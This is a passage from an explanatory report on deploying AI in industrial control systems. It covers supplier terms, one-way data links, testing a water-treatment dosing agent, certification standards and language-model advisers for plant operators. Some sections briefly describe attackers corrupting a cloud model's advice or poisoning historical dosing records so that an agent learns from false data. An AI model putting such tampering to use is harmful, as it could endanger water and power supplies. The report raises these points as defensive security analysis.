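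CISA and its partners say that an SBOM for AI should have the same minimum contents as one for any other software. For possible additions that describe AI systems, they refer readers to a paper by the G7's cyber security working group. An SBOM that meets only the minimum might therefore identify the program that runs the pump model but contain almost no information about the model itself.

Even a fuller list would not show how the model behaves. A model's behaviour depends largely on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two versions trained on different pumping stations could have identical software components and still give opposite advice about the same tank. A description of the training data would help, because it might show that the supplier used only stations much larger than this one. But the engineer can find out how often the model misses a clogged pump, or what it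 does when the level sensor sticks, only by testing it, preferably on her own station's readings.

An SBOM for the controller may also omit the cloud software that runs the model. The agencies' separate question about where suppliers host their models helps close this gap, but the answer can go out of date as soon as the supplier moves the service.

Some suppliers provide SBOMs for newer control systems, but legacy products rarely have them, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published in April with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. When a product has no SBOM, buyers can examine SBOMs for the supplier's other products and how the supplier handles vulnerabilities. They can also check whether it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to assign the public identifiers used to track security flaws.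 These checks provide evidence about a supplier's security practices, but not about whether its AI model gives good advice on equipment such as pumps.

### Diagrams, readings and what a model retains

CISA and its partners want companies to protect two classes of OT data. One is engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, equipment inventories, control logic and safety information. This data stays valuable for a long time because plants change slowly. A pumping station's wiring diagram might still be accurate in ten years, and it would show an attacker which relay cuts the power when the pressure gets too high.

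The other class, which the agencies call ephemeral data, consists of process readings such as voltage, temperature, pressure and flow. One flow reading is soon out of date, but a long series reveals how a site works. At one reading a minute, the six stations would send about 19 million values for level, flow and power in two years. If a brewery used most of the water from one station, the flow data would show when it brews.

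A trained model can preserve such patterns after the readings are deleted. The pump model, for example, might learn that flow rises sharply at five o'clock on weekday mornings. If the supplier deletes all 19 million values but keeps the model, anyone who can query it may still be able to recover the brewery's schedule from its predictions. The agencies warn that data used in training may remain accessible, or stored statistically, for longer, but they do not explain how to remove it. A contract that requires deletion of the readings should therefore also specify what happens to any model trained on them.

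A ban on training would be the safest term for confidentiality, but the same agencies recommend refining models with new OT data, and a model that isn't trained on this station's data may fit it badly. One compromise would be a separate model for each customer, which the supplier deletes when the contract ends. The company could also send less detail. The agencies suggest moving only the features or summaries that the AI needs. Hourly averages might be enough to choose a cheap time to fill the tank, but they would probably be too coarse to detect a clogging pump early.

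Engineering data can leave the plant more casually, as when an engineer uploads a control diagram to a supplier's chatbot to ask why an alarm keeps sounding. The agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially on systems that outsiders host or control. They also recommend tools that inspect what users enter into AI systems, which could stop the diagram from leaving the company.

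Data sovereignty concerns which governments have power over the data. The agencies warn that a business based in another country must obey that country's laws and may receive orders that conflict with its customer's interests. This risk remains even if the server is in the customer's own country, because a foreign government may still have power over the company that runs it. Encryption offers limited help because a cloud model usually needs the decrypted readings to make a prediction.

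The warning does not name any country or advise against using foreign suppliers. An American cloud company is also foreign to a Dutch utility, although agencies from both countries signed the guidance. CISA's zero-trust guide mentions the more restrictive option of choosing products by where the supplier designs, makes or assembles them.

### How a push-based link works

CISA and its partners prefer push-based architectures and recommend that these use one-way transfers and staging buffers with audit records. NCSC describes a similar design with two historians, which are archives of process data.

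1. **Source.** The controller sends its readings to a historian inside the OT network.
2. **One-way transfer.** A program on the OT side copies new readings to a second historian in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate part of the network between the plant and outside systems. Nothing can travel back over this link.
3. **Staging buffer.** The second historian holds the copy. The company checks that the data have the expected format and logs each request to read them.
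4. **Outside model.** The supplier's cloud service gets the readings from the buffer through an interface that verifies its identity. It never contacts the controller.
5. **Returned advice.** A warning appears on a computer in the office. The engineer compares it with the SCADA display and makes any change herself.

With a standing inbound connection, the supplier's cloud service would instead read the controller directly through a permanent remote login to the OT network. An attacker who stole the supplier's credentials could use the same login. If the network had no internal barriers, the attacker could reach every controller on it, and perhaps stop the pumps or change their limits. The push-based design removes this route into the network.

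A push-based link for readings does not stop an attacker from corrupting the cloud model's advice. Someone who took over the model could suppress warnings about a clogged pump or recommend filling the tank at the wrong time, and the engineer might comply. The link also doesn't protect against a malicious software update that the engineer installs herself. Updates still have to enter the plant, and CISA's zero-trust guide says attackers have compromised updates from trusted suppliers.

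A connection that starts inside the OT network can still carry data into it. NCSC recommends starting every connection from inside so that the company doesn't have to accept connections from outside. The controller in the example meets this condition because it starts the connection to the supplier's cloud. But the cloud's replies come back over the same connection, which is how the suggestions reach the controller's screen. If the controller also accepted new settings in those replies, an attacker who had broken into the cloud could change the settings without opening a connection to the plant.

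For this reason, NCSC also recommends one-way flows where possible. The simplest way is to use a protocol that needs no replies, with network rules that block them. High-risk sites can use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data through in only one direction, so a wrong setting cannot reopen the return path. But a diode does not check whether the data are safe. NCSC advises against installing one diode in each direction and relying on software to handle the untrusted incoming data, so adding a second diode is not enough to make a two-way AI link safe.

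The push-based design suits a model outside the plant better than AI built into plant equipment. The pump controller is inside the OT network, and its own link to the cloud bypasses the one-way transfer and the staging buffer. The guidance covers built-in AI and push-based designs in separate sections and doesn't address this conflict. The company could block the controller's link and send data to the cloud service from the DMZ historian, but only if the supplier's product can accept data that way. Otherwise, the company needs a version that runs on site or has to do without the feature.

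NCSC also says that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT equipment, whereas the December 2025 guidance only advises companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. CISA's zero-trust guide describes how companies can enforce such a separation inside a plant by setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. An AI system could then read the tank level but not change the pump's limits. A product designed to adjust the process would need some write permissions.

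### Supplier access under zero trust

Suppliers also need occasional access for repairs. NCSC recommends enabling a connection only when someone needs it. It also recommends routing the connection through a broker, an intermediate system in the DMZ that relays the session, so the supplier's laptop never connects directly to the controller. One well-maintained broker can serve every supplier and is easier to secure than a separate remote login for each. If attackers compromise one supplier, the company can cut off only that supplier.

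Zero trust extends this caution to every user and device. A company assumes an intruder may already be in its network and keeps checking identities and permissions, even for connections from inside. CISA and the other US agencies warn against wholesale use of office versions of zero trust in OT, where a failed login could keep staff from a machine in an emergency. They prefer technical controls on outside access but also accept physical or procedural ones, as long as the company can limit and monitor what third parties do. A small utility could start by unplugging the supplier's modem between sessions and having an engineer watch each one.

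MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports more demanding advice from Walid Dimachkie, a product manager at the security company Appgate. He urged US agencies to assume that contractors' devices may already be compromised. He said agencies should record each session, be able to end it immediately, and supply passwords automatically so that contractors never see them. Companies like Appgate sell access-control tools, so the advice also supports their sales. But the risk he describes applies equally to a technician who comes to repair an AI product.

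In October 2026, NSA issued its own zero-trust paper for OT. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the paper is mainly for owners of national security and defence systems, though NSA said it also applies to people who protect other critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov reported NSA's warning that AI in OT creates new attack surfaces and that attackers use AI to develop exploits faster. If attackers can exploit a newly published flaw sooner, an SBOM that a company can search immediately becomes more useful.

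### Whether a small buyer can obtain these terms

CISA and its partners tell companies to "demand", "require" and "negotiate", but they don't explain what to do if the supplier refuses. A national grid operator that buys thousands of controllers can get a supplier to rewrite its contract, but a company that buys six will probably be offered only the standard terms.

The small company can still enforce some of the demands itself, without a special contract. Before purchase, its engineer can block the controller's internet access for a week and see which functions stop. She can also refuse to connect the AI feature, test the off switch and keep wiring diagrams off the supplier's systems. The company does depend on the supplier's promises for notice of bad advice, limits on training and the location of the model. If the supplier won't make those promises, the company can treat the AI feature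 as unavailable and judge the controller without it.

Small utilities could also buy jointly or share one set of contract terms, so that a supplier that refused the terms would risk losing many customers. CISA's zero-trust guide recommends approved product lists and product certifications, which spare each buyer from investigating every supplier alone. These lists and certifications would help most if they covered a device's AI features as well as its security.

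Suppliers have publicly supported the agencies' later advice on networks. Rockwell Automation's *secure connectivity principles for operational technology* presents the January 2026 principles to its customers as a response to the risks of greater connectivity. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* describes "a maturing consensus" on how to apply zero trust to industrial systems. This support costs suppliers little, because customers pay for most of the network changes. A supplier would give up more by promising to report when its model gives bad advice or not to train on plant data.

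Pressure from larger customers might help. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition wants a binding directive for US federal civilian agencies, which use more than 8,000 owned or leased buildings with their own power, water and access-control systems, as Greig reported. If the directive included terms on built-in AI, suppliers might find it cheaper to offer the same terms to everyone than to maintain a separate federal version.

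## Approving and testing an AI system at a water utility

The third principle covers how a utility decides whether to run an AI product once it has found one and agreed terms. CISA and its partners ask companies to set up governance, fit AI into their existing security processes, test the system and check which rules and standards apply. Drayton Valley, a small town in Alberta, is a useful case because researchers have described its plant in detail and AI now sets one of the plant's chemical doses.

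### Drayton Valley's dosing agent

The town takes its water from the North Saskatchewan River. The plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes impurities clump together, and then draws the water through membrane filters that hold the clumps back. Several times a day, it backwashes the filters, running clean water through them in reverse to clean them. Adding too little coagulant leaves impurities in the water, while adding too much wastes money and can make the filters less efficient over time.

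Staff used to adjust the coagulant dose by hand. According to RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the company's software now sets the dose within limits that the control-room operators manage. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. RLCore reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and that the plant now responds to changing river water in one hour instead of twelve. (The company calls this a 95% improvement, but it is 92%.) Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* also reports a 15% cut in the water wasted during backwashing and describes the project as a low-risk way to innovate.

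Neither account mentions who approved the agent, which tests it had to pass or who audits it. The agent was already running in 2025 and the guidance came out that December, so the town can hardly have followed it. The approval process below is therefore an illustration, in which an invented town with nine waterworks employees wants to buy a similar agent.

### Who approves the agent and who answers for it

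The agencies want commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the chief information security officer. They also want the company to involve experts in OT, IT and AI, a cyber security team, and any AI supplier it needs for oversight. Everyone should know their tasks, to avoid disputes over liability after an incident. The invented town might assign the roles as follows.

| Role | Person in the invented town | Written duty |
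|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Town manager | Signs the approval and can withdraw it |
| Security chief | IT manager shared with the county | Accepts or rejects the security risks |
| OT expert and data owner | Plant supervisor | Keeps the sensors reliable and decides who may use their data |
| AI expert | Outside engineer, hired for ten days | Checks the supplier's test results |
| Model developer | Supplier | Reports each change to the model |
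| End users | Control-room operators | Set the dose limits and switch the agent off when necessary |
| Auditor | Engineer from a neighbouring utility | Reviews the agent once a year |

Written duties matter most when several people could have prevented a problem. Suppose moisture in a sensor makes the river look clearer than it is, and the agent cuts the dose overnight. The supervisor may have postponed cleaning the sensor, an operator may have set the lower dose limit too low, and the supplier may never have tested the agent with a dirty sensor. Because the table lists these duties, the town can at least establish who should have done what.

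Small organisations have trouble keeping these roles independent. The plant supervisor probably proposed the project, looks after its data and knows the plant best, so in practice the supervisor would also judge whether the system works. The outside engineer and the neighbouring auditor provide a second opinion. The agencies ask for regular audits and compliance testing but don't specify how often, and they don't require an independent auditor. A useful audit would compare a year of logged doses with the limits in force, find out who changed those limits and why, and confirm that the version in use is the one the town approved.

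The agencies tell companies to include AI in their existing risk assessments, vulnerability management and monitoring, rather than create a separate security programme for it. In the invented town, the agent's computer would go on the equipment inventory, its software would go on the patching schedule, and any change to its limits would need the same form as a change to a pump. The agencies add some measures specific to AI, such as logging access to the model and tracking which data leave the network. They also recommend MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It might alert the IT manager to the risk that an intruder could corrupt old dosing records so that the agent learns from false data.

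### The testing ladder

CISA and its partners describe a sequence of increasingly realistic tests. A company starts with low-fidelity tests, which are quick to repeat, then tests on realistic non-production systems with real hardware connected. Virtual controllers can speed up the work where physical effects don't matter. The AI system should enter production only after "sufficient testing", and the company continues testing it there.

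In a low-fidelity test, the invented town could replay a year of sensor records to the agent and see what doses it recommends. This would expose crude faults, such as treating a missing reading as zero. It would not show how the recommended doses would affect the water, because the records contain only the results of the doses staff chose.

A simulator could estimate those effects, but Drayton Valley had none. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) say in *GVFs in the Real World* that they lacked the resources to commission one. Alberta Municipalities presents avoiding "costly simulations" as an advantage of the project, but working without a simulator also removes a safe place to make mistakes.

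Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried to build a substitute for the plant from its records, to use in choosing an agent's settings, such as how quickly it learns. Forecasts from their two neural networks tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 time steps. Two simpler models, which assemble each forecast from similar moments in the records, gave realistic membrane pressures over 30,000 steps but did less well on other sensors. The agent in these experiments only predicted readings and never changed a dose. A substitute for testing a dosing agent would also have to predict the effects of doses that staff had rarely or never tried. According to Janjua and colleagues, plants typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day, whereas an agent may change it every few minutes.

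Organisations with more money can do better by continuing to use a simulator after the initial tests. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a South Korean system in which seven AI models predict the best coagulant dose every hour, and a virtual copy of the plant checks the predicted doses before the real plant uses them.

A virtual controller is a software copy of the PLC that runs the plant's own control program. *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) describes a fault-prone setting that this copy could reveal. On a small pilot plant in Drayton Valley, the chemical dose depended on two stored values, AUTO SP and DOSMAX. If AUTO SP was larger, the pump ran at its maximum of 10 millilitres a minute. Otherwise, the dose was 10 × AUTO SP / DOSMAX. With AUTO SP at 4 and DOSMAX at 10, the pump delivers 4 millilitres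 a minute. Someone who lowers DOSMAX to 5, thinking it caps the dose, will double the dose to 8. An engineer can find this in minutes on a virtual controller without using any chemicals, but a simulation that assumes the pump delivers whatever the AI agent requests would miss it.

The pilot plant is an example of the next stage, with a real PLC, real sensors and river water. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *ISL Adapt* explains that the treated water went to the sewer, so mistakes could not reach the town's taps. Tests with real water reveal delays that tests with a virtual controller cannot. When the dose on the pilot plant rose from zero to its maximum, organic carbon in the filtered water began to change after about 30 minutes and levelled off after about three hours. One of Liu's agents made a decision every three minutes, so it would make about ten decisions before it saw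 any effect of the first one and about sixty before it saw the full effect. An agent that does not account for the delay may keep raising the dose long after it has added enough.

The season of the test also matters. In Liu's first experiment, the agent learned to cut the dose to zero, which was the best choice in winter, when the river is frozen over and the water under the ice is clean. During the spring thaw, the river carries far more sediment and organic matter, so a utility that tested only in January could approve an agent that had learned only to set the dose to zero. A pilot plant also has different pipes and flows from the full plant, so the utility has to measure the delays again at full scale.

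In limited production, the invented town might first have the agent recommend doses that operators enter by hand. It could then let the agent control the dose within a narrow range on one of several filter lines, while staff run a similar line as before. The town needs the second line for a fair comparison because a mild spring would also reduce chemical use. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* shows how hard a fair comparison can be. Over ten months, the filter line with RLCore's agent went from letting water through less easily than the baseline line to letting it through more easily, which the company reports as a 25% gain. But another agent was running on the baseline line until September 2025, so for much of that period the comparison is between two AI systems.

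The Joint Principles also allow a company to start instead by asking the supplier how it tested the product and which software versions the tests depended on. A small utility will probably rely on this, but the supplier's tests cannot cover conditions in the local river. The Joint Principles also warn against exposing production data in test environments. Replaying plant records requires production data, so the utility would have to protect the test computer almost as carefully as the plant's own computers.

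### Setting a pass mark

The Joint Principles give no pass marks for any stage and don't define "sufficient". This is reasonable, since a dosing agent and a model that predicts bearing wear can't share one threshold. But a test is easy to pass if no pass mark was set in advance, especially when a town has already paid for the system. The invented town could write down marks like these before it starts.

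| Stage | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|
| Replay of plant records | Over a full year, the agent stays within the dose limits and raises an alarm for every missing or frozen reading |
| Virtual controller | The delivered dose is within 2% of the requested dose for every permitted combination of settings |
| Pilot plant | For eight weeks, including the spring thaw, the treated water meets every quality limit without staff correcting the dose |
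| One filter line | For three months, water quality is no worse than on the line that staff control |

Even after 30 days without an unacceptable dose, the town can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an agent that chooses one on about one day in ten. If an agent has a probability *p* of choosing an unacceptable dose on any day, and the days are independent, the chance of *n* days without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is still 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The town would need about three faultless years to rule out a rate of one failure a year. Consecutive days on a river are also similar, so 30 days in a row provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

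The town can't test for three years before every purchase, but it can limit the harm from a bad dose by having the PLC enforce dose limits, whatever the agent requests. The pass marks for those limits then matter more than the agent's, and engineers can test a fixed limit thoroughly on a virtual controller in an afternoon.

### Why certification is hard

The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of critical infrastructure. One such standard, IEC 61508 on functional safety, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, even the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years). By the formula above, a company would need around 34 years of faultless operation to demonstrate that through testing alone.

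IEC 61508 depends heavily on how engineers develop the software. They write down what the software must do to keep people safe, trace each requirement to a part of the design and to a test, and review the effects of every change before they make it. An engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out a rule such as "stop the dosing pump when the water stops flowing", but a neural network has no such lines. More training can also change its response to low flow while improving something else. The 2010 edition of the standard lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at the three higher safety integrity levels.

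Continuous learning makes approval harder because each update produces a version that nobody has certified. There are sound technical reasons for an agent to keep learning on a river that changes with the seasons. Janjua and colleagues found that an agent predicted the plant's readings better when it kept learning in operation than when it stopped after training on old records. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLCore says its newer product, RLTune, adapts continuously. Martha White co-founded RLCore and co-wrote both research papers on the plant's data, so the research and the product take the same approach.

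A utility can avoid much of the problem by not relying on the AI for safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An AI agent that controls dosing within limits fixed in a PLC can belong to the second group. The safety engineering then has to go into the limits, and the agent can keep learning as long as it cannot change them.

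### Standards still in preparation

The 2024 report describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements. A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to do that. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of the specification will contain requirements for the same three uses, and companies will apply it together with existing functional safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A utility buying an agent this year therefore can't ask for a certificate against a finished version.

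CISA and its partners instead name three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI): a guide to cyber security for AI models and systems, a set of baseline cyber security requirements for them, and a report on the security of the data supply chain. The baseline document, TS 104 223, is a specification, and the other two are technical reports. The specification could help the invented town ask a supplier how it protects a model from tampering. None of the three documents covers functional safety, so a product could satisfy them all and still add too much of a chemical to the water.

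NIST is preparing a profile that is closer to what a utility needs. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to these sectors. The profile is meant to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation, rigorous testing, old equipment and limited resources. It should also help operator companies state their requirements in terms suppliers can act on. The examples include optimisation systems that lose performance gradually under bad conditions and alert human supervisors, behaviour that would suit a dosing agent well.

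The concept note contains no tests or thresholds. NIST uses it to ask readers where current guidance is confusing or incomplete, so utilities can still influence the profile's content. No draft of the profile appears to have been published. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still linked only to the concept note and listed the framework itself as under revision.

### How lawyers and the water sector read voluntary guidance

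Although the guidance is voluntary, a court or regulator might use it to judge whether a utility took reasonable care. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks another voluntary text, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The same reasoning applies to this guidance, which nine government agencies signed. If the invented town's agent ruined a batch of drinking water, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask why the town had no written roles and no audit. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give the answer, and that would depend on local law.

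WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed the guidance on to its members. WaterISAC's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Offer Practical Starting Points for Water Utilities* says that utilities need not adopt every framework at once or run AI governance as a separate effort. It suggests that many begin by listing where they already use AI.

Andy Bochman of the consultancy West Yost is more demanding in *AI Guardrails #3*. He argues that water utilities can't count on the federal government or AI companies to set up safety governance, so they must do it themselves before any AI system goes live. He bases his advice on cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers design a plant so that a digital failure can do only limited physical harm. The fixed dose limits in the PLC are a simple example.

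### Whether small utilities can do the work

The obvious complaint about the third principle is that few small utilities have the staff for it. The United States has about 170,000 water and wastewater systems, according to GAO, and many cannot keep up with basic security. US law requires larger water systems to prepare emergency plans and assess their vulnerabilities, and they could naturally record the risks of an AI system in these assessments. Yet over 70% of the systems that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of this law, according to a 2024 EPA notice cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American Water Works Association cites an EPA finding that 55% of 160 utilities inspected in a year had critical vulnerabilities. The inspected utilities may not be typical, and neither figure measures staffing,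 but WaterISAC's *GAO Report* (2026) lists workforce shortages among the sector's continuing problems.

The guidance is voluntary, so a small utility can choose the measures it needs. This works well for low-risk systems. A town that uses a model only to predict pump wear can reasonably do without an AI expert or a pilot plant. Choosing this way works less well for an agent that sets a chemical dose, because the agencies don't rank the measures or adapt them to a utility's size. The town has to decide which measures it can safely skip, which requires much of the expertise it lacks. If courts treat the guidance as a benchmark, the town may also have to justify each omission.

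Drayton Valley solved the staffing problem by working with partners. Alberta Municipalities' *Town of Drayton Valley uses AI for water treatment* names the University of Alberta, Amii and the company ISL Adapt, with funding from the provincial agency Alberta Innovates. They gave a small town a pilot plant and years of research, which other towns can't expect to get with an off-the-shelf product. Money alone may not be enough either. Water Online (2026) describes a wastewater utility, the Central Valley Water Reclamation Facility, whose investment in advanced analytics software revealed gaps in its readiness to use it.

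Shared testing work would help utilities more than longer guidance. Water Finance & Management's *Research team awarded grant to test AI tools at WSSC Water* describes a two-and-a-half-year project at WSSC Water, a US utility, to test AI tools for plant operators. H2O Global News adds that the researchers will publish an implementation playbook for utilities of different sizes. If the playbook includes test procedures and pass marks, small towns could copy them and use their limited expert time to test for conditions specific to their own river. Until then, the invented town could have the agent recommend doses while staff control the pump. The town would give up some of the savings but need far less testing.

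## A language model that advises control-room operators

Advice needs less testing than automatic control only if the people who receive it catch its mistakes. A language model's mistakes are harder to catch because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Suppliers now sell such advisers for control rooms. In July 2026, Emerson announced five AI products for Ovation, its control system for power stations and water plants, and planned to launch them in the autumn (Emerson, 2026). One of them, described in Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent*, reads each alarm as it arrives, adds related alarms and process data, and shows the operator what is happening, why it matters and what to check first. This product requires a general assistant to which staff can upload the plant's procedures, according to Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water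 Operations*. Emerson calls the products agents but says they act only with human approval.

### One alarm from sensor to decision

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a similar assistant from GE Vernova in more detail. Two gas power plants use it to investigate alarms and shutdowns. It can read plant data but cannot write to the control system. Fu and Gabriel replayed an October 2025 shutdown caused by a compressor bleed valve, which lets air out of a gas turbine's compressor to keep the airflow stable.

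1. **Sensor.** The controller told the valve to move from 100 to 40, but the position sensor kept reading about 97.
2. **Alarm.** The controller detected the mismatch, raised a protection signal named L86CBPS_F_A and tripped the turbine, which means it shut the turbine down automatically. This step involved no AI.
3. **Lookup.** In the replay, a user asked what produces this signal. Conventional software searched a map of the plant's control logic and retrieved the rule. The signal turns on when the valve is out of position or the alarm has already latched, provided that a second condition is off and a third is on.
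4. **Explanation.** A language model on a server at the plant turned the rule into a few paragraphs of prose.
5. **Evidence.** A separate tool took the valve's command and position from the historian and found the mismatch there.
6. **Decision.** In live use, an engineer or control-room operator would now decide whether to send a technician to the valve and when to restart the turbine.

An assistant like Emerson's would also suggest an action before the sixth step, such as checking whether the valve is stuck.

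The third step saves the most time. Without the assistant, an engineer traces the signal backwards through block diagrams, which can take hours and require a senior engineer's expertise. In a 40-question test, GE Vernova's assistant typically answered in about five seconds.

In the fifth step, Fu and Gabriel take the historian's record as confirmation that the valve did not move, but a position sensor stuck at 97 would leave the same record. The repair depends on which is stuck, since a valve needs freeing and a sensor needs replacing. A technician can find out by looking at the valve, but a language model that reads only the record cannot distinguish the two faults.

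### Fabricated answers

The assistant's published answer about the bleed valve reproduces the rule correctly but probably misinterprets one of the signal names. It describes L14HS as a high-speed condition and TNK14HS2_SEL as one of several "tank level and pressure indicators". Both names contain 14HS, and a compressor bleed valve has no obvious connection with a tank, so the second signal is more likely to be a speed setting. Fu and Gabriel do not comment on this, though they warn that the prose may contain errors. An engineer who knows the naming system would ignore the mistake, but a new control-room operator might check a tank because of it.

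CISA and its partners have this kind of error in mind when they write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, which they define as fabricating a plausible but false response or false data. People who act on this false information may damage equipment, halt production or run the plant in an unsafe condition.

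Restricting the information a language model can draw on reduces fabrication. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) gave the small model gpt-4o-mini only verified facts about each fault and the required response, and found no invented equipment or failures in its explanations. The check was qualitative, and the paper reports no error rate.

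Fu and Gabriel compared two ways of supplying facts to the same model, Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters. In an earlier design, the model chose its own searches and sometimes answered without searching. In the final design, the model at most helps to classify the question, and fixed software does the searching. The average correctness score rose from 85% to 94%. Another language model scored the answers, and all the questions concerned the logic around one alarm, so the comparison between the designs is more informative than either score.

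A language model can misread manuals and drawings in ways that are easy to miss. GE Vernova's first prototype used a much larger Qwen model to read a 6,979-page printout of the control logic. About half the connections it reported were correct, and it copied only 36% of the equations exactly. It sometimes dropped the word "not" from a rule, which would reverse one of the conditions for the bleed valve alarm. The team had continued because the results for single pages looked plausible. They later learned that the engineering software could export the same logic as a table, so no AI was needed to read it. An operator company that plans to upload its manuals to an assistant should first check whether the information is available in such a form.

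### Where advice becomes a safety decision

The agencies' sentence concerns AI that makes safety decisions and does not forbid AI that informs them. The agencies also list recommendations to operators among the established or potential uses of AI. They don't say when informing a safety decision becomes making one.

Suppose the turbine trips at three in the morning and the grid needs its power. The screen shows "Probable cause: faulty position sensor. Suggested action: restart." The control-room operator is busy with other alarms and accepts. A human formally made the decision, but the language model supplied the diagnosis and the only option considered, and the operator just approved it. If the valve was actually stuck, the restart could damage the compressor.

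Emerson tells users that they remain responsible for reviewing and validating AI outputs, and the agencies also hold humans responsible for functional safety. Assigning this responsibility does not give operators more time or information to catch a mistake.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, argues that safety depends on the proposed action, not the answer. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the action may lack valid evidence, exceed someone's authority, break a procedure or fail to solve the physical problem. For example, the assistant could correctly diagnose a stuck valve but wrongly recommend a restart before anyone has freed it.

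An operator company could therefore classify suggestions by what happens if a wrong one gets accepted. The examples below are invented.

| Suggestion | If it is wrong and the operator accepts it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the valve's position record | A few minutes lost | Advice |
| Reduce the turbine's output | Lost production, with all protection still working | Advice, after a check against a second sensor |
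| Restart after a trip | Possible damage to the compressor | Safety decision: a technician inspects the valve first |
| Bypass the position alarm | The turbine loses a protection | Safety decision: an engineer approves it in writing, without counting the AI's suggestion as evidence |

The company could also configure the assistant never to suggest the last two. This would follow the agencies' sentence more closely than a warning label would, because a person in a hurry could still accept a suggestion that carries a warning.

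### How well language models diagnose faults

The strongest recent results challenge the agencies' view that AI is too unreliable. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested three 2026 models on a simulated chemical plant. Each model received the information an operator would have and chose one of twelve diagnoses and an action. The study ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different sensor noise.

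Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, gave the correct diagnosis at least once in 85% of its 39 runs, including all 15 in which the plant would otherwise have shut down. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost about a thirtieth as much, did so in 74%. These figures overstate how well the models would perform as advisers, because a model could make up to twelve attempts per run and needed only one correct diagnosis, whereas a control-room operator may act on the model's first diagnosis.

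The errors would also have been hard for a person to spot. In one run, Sonnet-5 with less reasoning misdiagnosed an imbalance in the raw materials as a sticking valve. It then recommended a series of permissible corrections, and the plant shut down. With more reasoning, the same model identified the imbalance and kept the plant running.

Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, concludes that the results contradict the assessment that language models are too unpredictable to rely on in or above a safety-critical control loop. The results weaken a general claim of unreliability, but the experiment covered one simulated plant, used only faults for which engineers had prepared remedies, and included no human operators for comparison. Alhazmi also leaves the safety instrumented system in place and claims no safety integrity level. The study therefore supports using these models to diagnose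 faults, but not to replace the equipment that protects people.

Results from large cloud models may not carry over to a plant that keeps its data on site and has to run a smaller model. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested four small models on 20 fault scenarios in another simulated chemical plant. Without AI, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. Three of the models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, cut this to between five and eight when their proposed actions were checked.

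Actions chosen by the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, led to 13 stops without any check, 7 when fixed rules screened them, and 15 when another language model judged them. A company that wants to filter out bad suggestions before operators see them should therefore start with fixed rules about what the plant permits. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action that the researchers evaluated could save the run. A good adviser would need to tell the operator this instead of offering the least implausible option.

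Tests of older models offer less evidence. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a GPT-4o assistant for a reactor test rig. The assistant quoted readings accurately, flagged impossible ones such as negative flow rates, and advised moving the control rods in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses. The system's developers ran this demonstration themselves and reported no error rate. The 2026 models have performed well in harder tests, but the tasks differ too much to measure the improvement.

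### Less searching, more messages

An assistant is most valuable when many alarms sound at once. One failed pump can set off low flow, low pressure and high temperature alarms in several parts of a plant, and the operator has to work out which came first. Emerson says its product condenses hundreds of such alarms into a short summary with the likely cause. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* adds that an assistant reduces searching through documents and supports less experienced staff. But less experienced staff are also the least able to recognise a wrong answer.

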